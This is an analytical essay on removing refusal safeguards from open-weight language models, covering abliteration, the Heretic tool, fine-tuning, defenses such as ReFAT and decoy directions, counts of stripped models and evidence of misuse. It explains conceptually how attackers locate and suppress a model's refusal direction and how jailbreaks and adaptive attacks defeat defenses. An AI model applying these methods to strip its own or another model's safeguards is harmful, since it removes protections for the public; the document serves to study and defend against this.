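Young answers with Kerckhoffs's principle, a rule from cryptography that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works, as long as the key remains secret. Trained refusal fails that test, so Young calls it a "speed bump" and not a security mechanism. The description seems right, but it supports removal less than it might appear to. Towns build speed bumps because most drivers slow down for them, even though determined drivers don't. Distributing models with refusals already removed takes away the obstacle for people who would never have removed them themselves.

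Adam Hadley, who runs the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, is concerned about how people use models after downloading them. Hadley (2026) explains in *Guardrails Under Test* that the developer of a closed model can see who is using it and for what. Nobody can see this when a model runs on a private computer. This privacy protects confidential files, but it also means that no provider can notice when someone moves from general questions about explosives to choosing a target.

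The evidence of harm is still limited. Tech Against Terrorism found no sign that terrorist or extremist groups were using the models it tested, apart from one extremist chatbot, according to The Express Tribune's *3 in 5 AI models fail terrorism safety tests* (2026). This is only weak evidence that such use is rare, since most of it would be invisible. Nobody can count the beneficial uses either, such as security tests and simulations that people run privately on stripped models, so neither side can establish its case with download numbers.

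### Facts, and who should decide

The two sides disagree partly about facts: how much legitimate work refusals prevent, how many people misuse stripped models, and whether an edit can remove bad refusals without removing good ones. Only the last has been tested much directly. The results so far support Weidmann's critics on abliteration, but give his supporters some reason to hope that more selective methods will work.

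Better methods wouldn't end the argument, because somebody still has to choose which refusals are bad. García-Ferrero and colleagues considered a refusal rate of 30% to 40% reasonable on their political questions, since some of the questions could be seen as inciting insurrection or involved activities with severe legal consequences. The large model ended up refusing 24%, so it answered at least 21 more questions than that range implied. Whether those extra answers were a further success or a mistake depends on whose view of political speech one accepts.

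García-Ferrero and colleagues also reversed the steering, which raised the large model's refusals of questions about world politics from 25% to nearly 50%, with little effect on other requests. Stronger steering raised the rate to 72%, with a modest rise in refusals of other requests. They suggest this for services that want to stay out of politics, but a government could use it to keep people from discussing the government.

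Weidmann wanted the user to decide. The startup Abliteration seems to agree, but a spokesperson told Wright that its models won't write about self-harm or describe child sexual abuse material. The company has replaced the original developer's limits with its own, so a customer who finds those too strict has the same complaint as before. Hugging Face's policy prohibits models designed to break into systems or write malicious code, but Stokel-Walker points out that a model without safeguards isn't necessarily designed for either purpose.

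Hadley's organization wants independent safety tests, stronger protection against the removal of safeguards, and restrictions on distributing altered models. According to The Express Tribune, Hugging Face told reporters that some of these recommendations could undermine open research. A rule aimed only at distribution would leave people free to alter their own copies, and that freedom is the hardest part of Weidmann's case to dispute. But such a rule wouldn't have satisfied him, because his argument about power depends on ordinary people having access to unrestricted models. He was also working to keep Heretic accessible in case hosting sites took down the models themselves.

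## What developers and defenders have done with the results

One argument for publishing is that defenders will use the results, and many have. Researchers built a defense based on the refusal direction within five months of the April 2024 post that announced it, and at least six more have followed. It is much less clear that open models have become harder to strip of their refusals. Few developers have reported testing their own models with the safeguards removed.

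### Learning to refuse without the refusal direction

In *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) studied four kinds of jailbreak prompts. They found that successful prompts all shifted a model's internal activity away from the refusal direction, so that a harmful request looked more like a harmless one. When they restored activity along that direction to its usual strength, the jailbreaks largely stopped working. Jailbreak prompts and edits to the weights therefore seemed to disable the same refusal mechanism.

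Their defense, ReFAT, often suppresses the refusal direction during training while the model processes a harmful request, and trains the model to refuse anyway. The model therefore has to learn other ways of recognizing harm. The direction changes as the weights change, so the researchers recalculate it every few steps. They then suppressed the refusal direction in three models and made 400 harmful requests. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR), averaged over three judges.

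| Model | Original | After ordinary refusal training | After ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Ordinary refusal training used the same examples but did not alter the refusal direction. It barely helped Llama 3, so the improvement there came from altering the direction. On Gemma, ordinary training accounted for about two thirds of the improvement.

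ReFAT also made jailbreak prompts less effective. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request succeeded 29.9% of the time against the original Llama 3 and 11.5% of the time after ReFAT. This defense may be the least controversial benefit of the research on the refusal direction. A company with a closed model could train it this way, and users couldn't edit the weights to remove the defense. But Yu and colleagues tested ReFAT only on open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

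In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) trained models on longer refusals to try to make refusal harder to remove. They suspected that ordinary refusals are easy to remove because they are short and nearly identical, which concentrates them in one pattern inside the model. They had GPT-4o write refusals to 4,289 harmful requests, and each refusal included a neutral overview of the topic, a plain refusal and an ethical reason. They then trained three small models on these and 5,711 ordinary exchanges.

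Abliteration cut the original models' refusal rates from 93–100% to 14–21%, while the retrained models still refused 91–97% of harmful requests. It also did more damage to the retrained models. The retrained Llama-2 7B dropped from 46.4% to 41.8% on a test of general knowledge, while the original lost less than a point. A defender would welcome that, because it suggests that an attacker can no longer remove refusal without damaging the rest of the model.

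But Abu Shairah and colleagues tested only one kind of removal, which existed before the defense did, on models with at most 7 billion parameters. Someone who knew about the longer refusals might look for a different edit.

### A decoy for the attacker

To abliterate a model, an attacker first has to find its refusal direction by comparing the model's activity on harmful and harmless requests. In *Decoy Direction Optimization*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026) interfere with this comparison by altering a small part of the network so that harmful requests also produce a strong second pattern, unrelated to refusing. The attacker then finds and removes mostly this decoy, leaving the real refusal direction in place.

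They prove a limit on how much of the real direction such an attacker can catch. In the simplest case, where refusal is a single direction and the attacker removes one pattern, it reduces to:

overlap = refusal part of the measured difference ÷ whole measured difference

The overlap ranges from 0, when the attacker has missed the refusal direction entirely, to 1, when the attacker has found it exactly. If the refusal part has a strength of 1 and the decoy, at right angles to it, has a strength of 10, the whole difference has a strength of √(1² + 10²), or about 10.05. The overlap is then 1/10.05, or about 0.1.

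An attacker can also remove several patterns at once, and the defender then needs several decoys. If the total strength available is B, each of k equal decoys can have a strength of at most B/√k, so each of four decoys can be only half as strong as a single decoy. Muhamed and colleagues saw this trade-off when they divided the decoy into four groups. Protection improved against attackers who removed many patterns, but the success rate of the simplest attack rose from 10% to 27%.

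Their main experiment used Llama 3 8B. Suppressing the refusal direction gave an attack success rate (ASR) of 85.1% on the undefended model and 1.8% on the defended one. They also ran an automated tool that searches for the most effective weight edit. The decoy cut the ASR of the tool's best result in 200 trials from 88.7% to 18.0%. They also simulated an attacker who repeats the search after each removal. The table compares their method with ReFAT and with RepBend, which uses training to reshape a model's internal patterns.

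| Defense | Refusal direction suppressed | Automated tool | Attacker who adapts | Harmless but risky-sounding questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 88.7% | not given | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 98.4% |
| Decoy | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 91.6% |

The 65% figure is for an eight-group version of the decoy, designed to withstand repeated removal. ReFAT still resists the attack it was trained against, but the automated tool succeeds against it almost as often as against a model with no defense. ReFAT also made the model refuse about 40% of harmless questions that sound risky.

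RepBend has the best results in the table, but it doesn't work as well on every model. Suppressing the refusal direction still had an ASR of 81.0% on Mistral 7B after RepBend. A developer who chose a defense based on its Llama 3 scores could therefore release a different model with very little protection.

In a paper written to protect models, Muhamed and colleagues also introduced a new attack that adapts to the defense. They acknowledge that it is stronger than earlier versions, but describe it as a natural extension of public methods and think the defensive benefit outweighs the risk. They were probably right to include it, since the decoy would have looked nearly perfect without it.

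### A wider comparison

A defense can score well against attacks by damaging the model. *Abliteration Mitigation via Refusal Aliases* (2026) describes a defense that disguises the activity associated with refusal. Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, tested it on Qwen2.5 7B and found very little harmful output under any of five attacks, but only about half of the model's answers were coherent. In one example, the model began to provide a document and then trailed off into nonsense.

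Brugere and colleagues, who work at JPMorgan, therefore used a score that penalizes broken models:

score = (1 − harm) × worst behavior measure × share of knowledge kept

Harm is the average rating a trained judge gives across the attacks. The behavior measures are the shares of answers that are coherent, that address the question, and that don't refuse a harmless request. For refusal aliases on Qwen2.5 7B, the score is about 0.94 × 0.53 × 0.85, or 0.42. The undefended model gives far more harmful answers but otherwise works properly, so it scores 0.47.

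Researchers compared six published defenses and one of their own on eight models with between 1 billion and 14 billion parameters. Every published defense scored below the undefended model on at least one of the eight, and ReFAT did so on five. The tests used default settings, and tuning improved some defenses by as much as 0.32, so careful developers could do better. But a defense that makes a model worse unless it is carefully tuned is hard to recommend to developers who have little time for tuning.

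The researchers' own method, INSEP, trains a model so that harmful and harmless requests look alike along the refusal direction, which leaves an attacker less to find. It averaged 0.80 across the eight models, compared with 0.47 for no defense. The researchers chose the attacks and the scoring for a comparison that their own method won, so another group should repeat it. They acknowledge that the attackers in the test mostly used the same prompt collections that INSEP trained on. The decoy defense appeared too late for them to include.

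Publishing these failures could help an attacker choose a target. Brugere and colleagues considered this risk and published the scores, but no altered models. They decided that withholding the results would be worse, because developers would keep relying on defenses that didn't work. This argument for disclosure is stronger than that of most papers on refusal removal, because the developers who need the warning haven't released their models yet.

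### Fine-tuning still works

Brugere and colleagues left fine-tuning out of their main comparison but ran a small test on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model. After a short course of harmful fine-tuning, the undefended model had a harm score of 0.73. The seven defended models scored between 0.71 and 0.79, and four of them did worse than the undefended one. The model defended with INSEP scored 0.72. Under the most damaging abliteration attack, but without fine-tuning, INSEP had kept the same model's score to 0.15, compared with 0.83 without a defense.

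The most effective defense against abliteration offers almost no protection against fine-tuning, the older method of removing refusals. Even a perfect defense against abliteration would only return open models to where they were in 2023, when removing refusals required fine-tuning.

Other researchers have tried to protect models against fine-tuning itself. Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) examined two such safeguards in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*. TAR trains a model against simulated fine-tuning attacks, and SEAM is designed to make harmful fine-tuning ruin the model's general abilities. In most of their tests, the safeguarded models had an ASR below 10% without an attack. Simpler, already well-known methods that need no further training raised it to between 16% and 96%.

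SEAM did worst, with its ASR on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model rising from at most 2% to 73%, 96% and 93% on three collections of requests. TAR resisted better, but the model's accuracy on a general knowledge test fell from 68.0% to 47.4%, a loss that few developers would accept. The paper's results for TAR are also inconsistent, with both 33% and 77% given for what it describes as the same search on one collection.

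The high figures partly reflect the number of attempts. For the 8-billion-parameter model, Kuo and colleagues tried up to 96 versions of an attack on each request and counted a success if any version worked. But an attacker doesn't need that many. A single version, chosen in advance using other requests, succeeded against SEAM on 58% of the first collection, compared with 73% for the full search. On another collection, the single version succeeded on only 8% of requests, but ten versions reached 93%.

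Kuo and colleagues also offer a defense, which simulates abliteration during training. It reduced the ASR of abliteration from 93% to 49% on a small Gemma model. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, it helped against abliteration but not against fine-tuning. Combined with TAR, it lowered the ASR from 99% to 67% for abliteration and from 77% to 43% for fine-tuning. They think safeguards that make refusals harder to remove but leave the dangerous knowledge in place will always remain open to attack. The evidence so far fits that view, since an attacker needs only one way to reach what the model already knows.

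### Safety from the start of training

Developers can also intervene earlier, during pre-training. Agnihotri, Jakubassa and colleagues (2025), in *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration*, studied six versions of a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Its makers had varied the training text, for example by filtering out unsafe material, rewriting it as educational or cautionary text, tagging harmful text, or adding conversations with refusals. Agnihotri and colleagues added four ordinary open models, suppressed the refusal direction in a copy of each of the ten, and gave all 20 systems the same 100 requests, half of them harmful.

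The version that combined all the measures had the smallest drop in refusals when its refusal direction was removed, and it still refused most of the harmful requests. The version trained on filtered and rewritten text refused more than any other at first, but answered many of the same requests after the removal. Testing the models only before the removal would have wrongly ranked the second version above the first.

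Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that training a model only to refuse is the most fragile approach. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because none of the six versions had refusal training alone. Their attack may also have been weak, since it removed no refusals from an ordinary Qwen3 model, whereas Muhamed and colleagues raised the attack success rate on an undefended Qwen3 8B from 8.5% to 90.7%. The combined version might not withstand a stronger attack, and nobody has shown that the approach works on a model large enough to be dangerous.

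If developers had adopted defenses like these, it should be harder to remove refusals from newer open models. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) compared an older and a newer release in five pairs drawn from four model families, using 972 harmful requests. After established forms of abliteration, the change in refusal rate from the older model to the newer one ranged from a drop of 1 percentage point to a rise of 37. With a newer method, it ranged from a drop of 26 points to a rise of 34.

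Only one of these differences, in the Olmo family, clearly exceeded the variation between repeated runs. In the Gemma family, the newer model's apparent resistance came from one collection of requests for malicious code, and the result reversed on public test sets. The Olmo result is encouraging, but Young did not establish its cause. A change in architecture can make an edit less effective even if the developer did not intend it.

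Russinovich's *Fool's Gold* assumes that the attacker will succeed in removing refusal and tries to make the resulting answers false. This could thwart people who lack the expertise to tell whether instructions would work. It would also make an altered model unreliable for security testers and safety researchers, and false instructions about dangerous materials could injure whoever followed them. Developers could combine the method with one that protects refusal, so an attacker would have to defeat both.

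### What developers test before release

Besides building defenses, developers can use this research to test their own models without refusals, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss in August 2025. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, by Eric Wallace and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained the model to be as capable as possible in harmful biology and hacking, then compared it with other models.

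Even after this training, gpt-oss was less capable than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk in both areas. In biology, it may have slightly exceeded what other open models could do. OpenAI considered these results when it decided to release the model, which is the kind of decision that advocates of publication hope to inform. However, the test used fine-tuning, so earlier work on that method deserves at least as much credit as work on the refusal direction.

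Adam Hadley of Tech Against Terrorism wants developers to try to remove their own models' safeguards before release and report what happened. He wrote in 2026 that he knew of no major open-weight release whose developer had published such a test. OpenAI did remove gpt-oss's safeguards and publish the outcome, which is most of what Hadley asks for. But it measured how dangerous the altered model was, not how hard it was to alter, so gpt-oss isn't a counterexample if Hadley means a test of whether the model resists abliteration.

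OpenAI's version is arguably the more useful test for an ordinary model, because people can predict that the model's refusals can be removed but not what it will be able to do without them. Testing how well safeguards resist removal becomes important when a developer says that they will last.

Hadley's concern comes partly from a benchmark his organization published in July 2026. It graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, 23 of them open, to requests for help with terrorism. Each model got each request once, with no jailbreaks or follow-up questions. The models refused outright 57% of the time, and about a third of the answers gave meaningful help. Two models whose refusals had been removed complied with 89% and 100% of the requests.

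These figures show that models sometimes refused little to begin with. Across the benchmark, models refused about 80% of requests about explosives but complied with roughly two thirds of those on topics such as avoiding detection. Claiming to be a researcher, without changing the technical question, raised compliance from 17% to 42%. Removing a model's refusals therefore makes more difference where its developer has trained it well to refuse than where it already complies. The benchmark covered only 26 of the 152 kinds of misuse that the organization had identified, so the overall averages depend heavily on which ones it chose.

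Hadley also wants specialists to build public benchmarks that measure a model's willingness to help separately from how useful its help is. If a capable model's safeguards are easy to remove, he thinks the developer may need to restrict access to it or not release it. He would extend the duty to companies that run open models for others, which could check customers who make large-scale use of models with their safeguards removed. That proposal could affect models that are already public, but only when people run them on someone else's computers.

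Governments have begun to test some open models before release. Hadley cites a British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 that appeared four days before its developer, Moonshot AI, published the weights in July 2026. On a simulated cyberattack with 32 steps, the model reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the best American systems. The evaluators tested the version running on Moonshot's own servers, with its safeguards on. Those safeguards didn't stop it from trying to write exploits, so a copy with its refusals removed might not do much better at that task. The test is less informative about subjects that the model does refuse.

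Competitors also run tests. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic tested Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which lost most of its refusals after abliteration. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with Z.ai's, and it benefits if customers come to see open models as unsafe. That is a reason to check the result rather than dismiss it, and other researchers can check it because the weights are public. Z.ai had already released the model, so the test could not affect the release decision.

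### Help for future models and for released ones

Almost all of the defensive work helps only unreleased models, because developers have to apply ReFAT, longer refusals or safer pre-training data before publishing the weights.

Muhamed and colleagues hope that hosting sites could add their decoy to models before distributing them. One run takes about two minutes on a single processor, so a site could treat many models. But they assume in their experiments that the attacker has no copy of the original model and doesn't fine-tune. Anyone who wants to remove refusals from a well-known open model can use the original instead of the protected copy. The decoy could be more useful for a new variant that a site receives before anyone else, although many variants differ little from a public model.

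Once a model has been released, measuring what it can do is more useful than trying to defend it. Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 could write working exploits for some known browser flaws. Browser makers can use that finding to judge how quickly they need to get updates to their users, even though it can't make the model refuse. This use depends on knowing what the model can do once its refusals are removed, which doesn't require a new method of removing them.

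Defenders start at a disadvantage because new removal methods also work on models that have already been released. This should matter less over time if open models keep improving, because the most dangerous ones will be those that developers haven't yet released, which an effective defense could still protect. Such a defense would have to withstand both fine-tuning and abliteration without reducing a model's abilities more than developers would accept. According to Hadley, no open-weight laboratory had convincingly demonstrated one in public by the summer of 2026.

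## What misusers and sellers have done with the results

People who wanted models without refusals started using the refusal direction less than seven weeks after it was published, and researchers built the first defense from it within five months. *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* was posted on 27 April 2024. On 13 June, Labonne (2024) published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial for Hugging Face users that credited the post and included free code. The full paper on the refusal direction came out four days later. Withholding it would have achieved very little, since the tutorial had already explained the main result to hobbyists.

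Arditi and colleagues argued that publication would not substantially change the risk, because people could already remove a model's refusals by fine-tuning. Some evidence is now available to test that claim, but much more of it covers how many models people have modified this way than how those models have been used.

### From one tutorial to thousands of models

*Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) gives one of the first large counts of models that uploaders label as having no refusals. A program searched Hugging Face for words used in those labels and kept only text-generating models. By 9 September 2025, it had found 8,608 repositories (pages that usually hold one model each) from 1,303 accounts. The repositories had about 43.1 million downloads in total.

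One of the search words was "roleplay", so the total may include models built for fiction that still refuse. The download count may also overstate the number of users, because the same person may download a model again on another machine. Hugging Face held over two million models at the time, so the altered ones made up about 0.4% of the site. One popular unaltered model, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen, had 38.4 million downloads.

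To check the labels, Sokhansanj put 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Sokhansanj chose one altered model from each family and favored large and recent ones, so the 20 were not a random sample. Still, the wide gap suggests that most of the labels were accurate.

A later study, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026), counted 3,471 original stripped models published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. It separately counted 8,164 repositories that only compressed or repackaged a stripped model. These totals are estimates, because a language model sorted the repositories and nobody checked its labels against human ones.

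Other counts cover only abliterated models or rely on the tags that uploaders choose. *One Pass to Break Them All* (Orr, 2026), a study from the AI security company Alice, gives one such count for March 2026, and journalists have published others.

| Date | What the count covers | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Abliterated models | about 600 | NPR |
| September 2025 | Repositories matching a list of words, including copies | 8,608 | Sokhansanj |
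| March 2026 | Original stripped models | 3,471 | 10a Labs |
| March 2026 | Compressed or repackaged copies | 8,164 | 10a Labs |
| March 2026 | Abliterated models | over 4,800 | Orr |
| May 2026 | Abliterated models | over 6,000 | NPR |
| July 2026 | Models tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 | Stokel-Walker |

Of these rows, the three counts of abliterated models come closest to a single series, and they suggest roughly tenfold growth in about two years. The rows together don't show one trend, because the earlier, broader searches gave larger totals than the later, narrower counts.

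Much of the recent growth came after Weidmann released the automated tool Heretic in late 2025. According to 10a Labs, uploaders published about 89 original stripped models a month in the 22 months before its release and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. Comparing these averages may exaggerate the jump, since production was probably rising anyway. But in November 2025 Heretic accounted for 132 of roughly 238 new models, and the other 106 still exceeded the earlier monthly average. The tool seems to have added to the supply without displacing other methods.

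The tool also brought in new people. The number of accounts that had ever published an original stripped model rose from about 640 to at least 1,055. The average was 29 new accounts a month before the tool and 92 a month after it.

### Refusal counts as a target and as advertising

Heretic tries many versions of an edit. For each one, it counts the test requests the altered model still refuses and measures how far the model has drifted from the original, then looks for versions that score low on both. Researchers had used the refusal count to check whether an intervention worked. Heretic uses it to choose which edit to try next, and users rely on it to choose which one to keep.

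Using the count this way also makes it less reliable. Suppose 200 versions of an edit all leave a true refusal rate of 10%, and a tool tests each on 100 requests. If the results vary independently, the lowest count will typically be about 3 refusals. In practice the tool tests every version on the same requests, so the results aren't independent and the distortion is probably smaller, but the selected version will still tend to look better than it is. An advertised count is much more reliable if it comes from requests that the search didn't use.

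Uploaders advertise refusal rates. Stokel-Walker describes one who claims that a stripped version of GLM-5.3 refuses 7.5% of harmful requests. 10a Labs reports that a company commissioned its own stripped model, for which it cites a refusal rate of 2.2%. A customer can't tell which model refuses less without knowing which requests each was tested on and how the responses were judged.

The research probably helped toolmakers more by supplying public collections of harmful requests, which save them the work of writing a test, than by reporting results as a percentage. Anyone trying to remove refusals would have thought of counting them.

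### Selling access and selling protection

Wright reports that on 31 August 2026 the startup Abliteration launched a service based on GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released earlier that month. Customers need only an account, since the company has already removed the model's refusals and runs it for them. This kind of business seems fairly new. In October 2025 Sokhansanj found one uncensored model among the 529 on a large service that rents out access to language models.

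The company also sells a way to restrict the model. According to *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, customers can write their own rules, and the system applies them to allow, refuse, rewrite, redact or escalate each request. A hospital could use this to hide patients' details from the model. A customer who writes no rules is subject only to the company's own few limits. A hosted service could in principle watch for misuse, but the company advertises that it retains no data by default.

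One of the founders justifies the service as a way for defenders to "move as fast as possible" by imitating attackers, according to SC Media's *abliteration ai launches service for uncensored ai models*. In the same article, AI safety expert Andrew Yoon compares abliterated models to "sociopaths" and expects people to do harm with them. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American research institute, objected that US companies were selling dangerous capabilities without oversight. A Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI安全擔憂之際 Abliteration反其道推「不說不」模型* (2026), adds that no US federal policy requires developers to build particular safeguards into their models, and that the government's voluntary safety checks don't cover open models.

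Refusals can hinder defenders. In July 2026, Hugging Face was fighting off an attacker and turned to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, after a commercial model refused to help, according to SiliconANGLE's *Hugging Face uses open-weights Z.ai GLM 5.2 to battle attacker* (2026). This is good evidence for the startup's complaint about closed models, but weaker evidence that defenders need a model with its refusals removed, since an ordinary open-weight model seems to have sufficed.

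Other companies use refusal removal to sell protection. Alice, which tests the safety of models for their developers, published Orr's study in March 2026. Orr abliterated five models with ordinary safety training and gave each one 110 direct harmful requests. The models complied with 5.8% of the requests before abliteration and 98.0% after.

Orr's 98% compliance rate is well above the 80.0% that Sokhansanj measured, even though Orr counted partial answers as refusals and Sokhansanj counted them as compliance. The requests differed, which may explain some of the gap. Orr also tested models fresh from the tool, while Sokhansanj tested models that other people had uploaded, some of them compressed. Someone who downloads a model with its refusals removed may therefore get one that complies less often than Orr's 98% suggests.

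The study also shows little about how useful the answers were. Orr capped each one at 512 tokens (fragments of text), or roughly 400 words, which leaves little room for a serious piece of malicious software. Orr also acknowledges that the test didn't measure whether the answers were correct. Alice's marketing nevertheless calls stripped models "the perfect accomplice" for crimes such as building bombs, a claim that a test of willingness to answer can't establish. It also mentions six model families, whereas the paper covers six models from five families.

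Orr defends publishing by pointing out that people already use abliteration widely and have downloaded abliterated models millions of times. In 2024 Arditi and colleagues defended publishing abliteration by pointing to fine-tuning in the same way. Both arguments are reasonable, but Orr's relies on the popularity of the method that Arditi and colleagues were defending.

### What Hugging Face takes down

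Hugging Face prohibits models designed for breaking into systems, and in early October 2026 it removed a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. Stokel-Walker found that the same uploader still offered several other models described as unrestricted or abliterated, including another version of GLM-5.3 that users could download after accepting conditions. Other uploaders were still advertising models for offensive hacking in November. Hugging Face didn't respond when asked why it had removed one model and left the rest.

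The company can act quickly if it judges the purpose of a model stripped of refusals by its description, but an uploader can then comply by rewriting the description. Judging by what the model can do would require the company to remove many models that security testers use, and perhaps some unaltered ones.

Removing an original also leaves its copies in place. 10a Labs calculates an average of 2.4 repackaged copies per original, most of them made by other accounts and some hosted on other sites. It sees more promise in targeting the repackaging, because three accounts produced 52% of the copies. Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj tracked. A host that wanted to make stripped models harder to find could start with a few accounts.

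One of the three big repackagers had converted more than 26,000 models, of which only about 6% were stripped of refusals, so banning its account would mostly remove ordinary models. The host could instead tell repackagers not to convert stripped models, but their work is partly automated and somebody else could take it over.

### Price, skill and hardware

Lermen and colleagues removed the refusals from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200 in 2023, and Arditi and colleagues did the same to a model of that size for less than $5 in 2024. The extra $195 or so would have deterred few people with the skill to use either method, though the saving is large as a percentage.

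The cost of the method matters even less once people share the resulting model. The repositories Sokhansanj counted averaged about 5,500 downloads each, excluding those with no download figures. At that rate, $200 comes to less than 4 cents per download, and $5 to about a tenth of a cent. A few popular models raise the average, but even with 100 downloads, the $200 method would cost only $2 per download.

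The price has also risen. Vonk (2026) reports in *Open weights, no brakes* that removing the safeguards from GLM-5.3 cost about $1,200, probably because it is a much larger model. A startup or a criminal gang could easily afford that.

Before Heretic, people who wanted to remove a model's refusals had to understand its internal workings or know how to fine-tune it. The arrival of 92 new accounts a month suggests that this had deterred many people. People who only wanted to use a model without refusals never needed these skills, since ready-made ones were already circulating in 2023.

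10a Labs found some evidence that the difficulty of installing stripped models had held users back. It searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and identified 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. Programmers were creating about 30 of these applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. The rise began in mid-2025, months before Heretic, so Heretic can't have started it. At about the same time, a second distribution site was making stripped models much easier to install, though the timing doesn't prove that this caused the rise. Of the applications, 43% mention that site and 14% mention downloading directly from Hugging Face.

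One family of models powers 30% of the applications, and its maker removed refusals mainly by fine-tuning. Those applications could exist even if nobody had discovered the refusal direction, and they are the best evidence for what Arditi and colleagues claimed in 2024.

Abliteration may still have been a real improvement for people who relied on ready-made models. Orr tested a model that its maker had fine-tuned specifically to remove safety restrictions, and it refused 47 of the 110 requests. After abliteration, it complied with 107. Lermen and colleagues had shown that fine-tuning can work much better than that, but the stripped models people could download were not always as compliant as the best ones researchers could make.

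Hardware is a different kind of barrier, because a larger model needs more memory:

memory in gigabytes ≈ billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers usually publish models with 16 bits per parameter, and repackagers often compress them to 4, with some loss of quality.

| Model size | Memory at 16 bits | Memory at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 35 GB |
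| 2.8 trillion (the size of Kimi K3) | 5,600 GB | 1,400 GB |

An ordinary laptop can run the compressed version of the smallest model, which probably explains why 10a Labs found that 41% of the repositories held models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Repackaged copies therefore help users more than the original stripped model does, because they require less powerful hardware and less skill. But Kimi K3 is too large for a home computer even after ordinary compression. Someone without a large budget can use a stripped model of that size only if somebody else runs it, so a commercial host may now add more to the risk than another paper on how to remove refusals.

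### Evidence of misuse

The most direct evidence concerns cybercrime. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly use uncensored models to run malicious services. This doesn't show how many victims the services have, or whether the services would have failed if they had used a jailbroken commercial model instead.

10a Labs classified 411 of the 1,643 applications on GitHub (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The others included chatbots, security tools and programs for processing documents, and could serve either good or bad ends. A language model also made these judgments, without a human check. Most of the applications attracted little interest, with an average of about seven "stars", the site's equivalent of a bookmark. The malicious ones show that some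 people want stripped models for bad reasons, but not that anyone has used these applications to hack or defraud people.

NPR reported that a user of a cybercrime forum asked how to get around a model's safeguards to make scam calls, and another user recommended Heretic. It also reported that someone in a chat room for Islamic State supporters claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research an attack on a building. Neither anecdote shows that anyone went on to commit a crime, and people in such places may exaggerate.

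Tech Against Terrorism, which Hadley runs, tracks more serious cases. By July 2026 it had listed more than 30 real plots or attacks in which people had used AI as an assistant. These cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. The published totals don't separate stripped models from ordinary chatbots. NPR notes that people have planned mass violence with popular chatbots whose safeguards were in place, so ordinary chatbots could account for most or all of the list. The totals also don't show that the attacks would have failed without AI.

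A tracker is unlikely to find many cases involving stripped models yet. Hadley points out that prosecutions reflect conduct from months or years earlier. A model on a suspect's own computer also leaves no records with a provider, so investigators would have to find the model and work out what part it played.

Hadley also responds to people who doubt that terrorists will take up new technology. He agrees that terrorists usually prefer cheap, simple tools, but thinks a stripped model on a private computer fits that description almost perfectly. An ordinary chatbot also fits it, since it requires no installation, and many unaltered models gave meaningful help in his organization's tests. A stripped model's main advantages for a terrorist are privacy and reliability, which matter more to someone planning over weeks than to someone with a single question.

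The *International AI Safety Report 2025*, in its November update, describes modified open-weight image models as the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. People have clearly altered open models to do serious harm on a large scale, though this harm doesn't come from research on refusal in language models, and image generators are easier to run at home. The lack of similar evidence for language models with their refusals removed is therefore only mildly reassuring.

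### How far open models trail closed ones

In 2024 Arditi and colleagues could assume that a model with its refusals removed wouldn't be capable enough to do much damage. Since then the gap between open and closed models has narrowed. In November 2025 the *International AI Safety Report 2025* put the best open models less than a year behind the best closed ones. In August 2026 *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* put the lag at "only several months". Raschka estimated it at 93 days for December 2026.

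Tests of hacking ability show a similar change. Vonk gives the figures behind Anthropic's report comparing GLM-5.3, an open model, with Claude Mythos Preview, a closed one. Anthropic had decided five months earlier that Mythos Preview was too dangerous to release publicly. GLM-5.3 built a complete exploit for a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On a second set of 100 harder tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.3's predecessor, GLM-5.2, had failed on all of them.

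George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, told a conference in November 2026 that "frontier capability is available to anyone, regardless of intent, with no guardrails", according to Stokel-Walker. This is truer of hosted models than of downloaded ones. Estimates of the gap between open and frontier models describe the largest open models, but most people can run only small ones, and a stripped model with 8 billion parameters is much further behind. Abliteration's customers could use a stripped GLM-5.3 within weeks of its release, so the 2024 argument about weak models no longer applies to models people can rent, though it still applies to those most people can run on a laptop.

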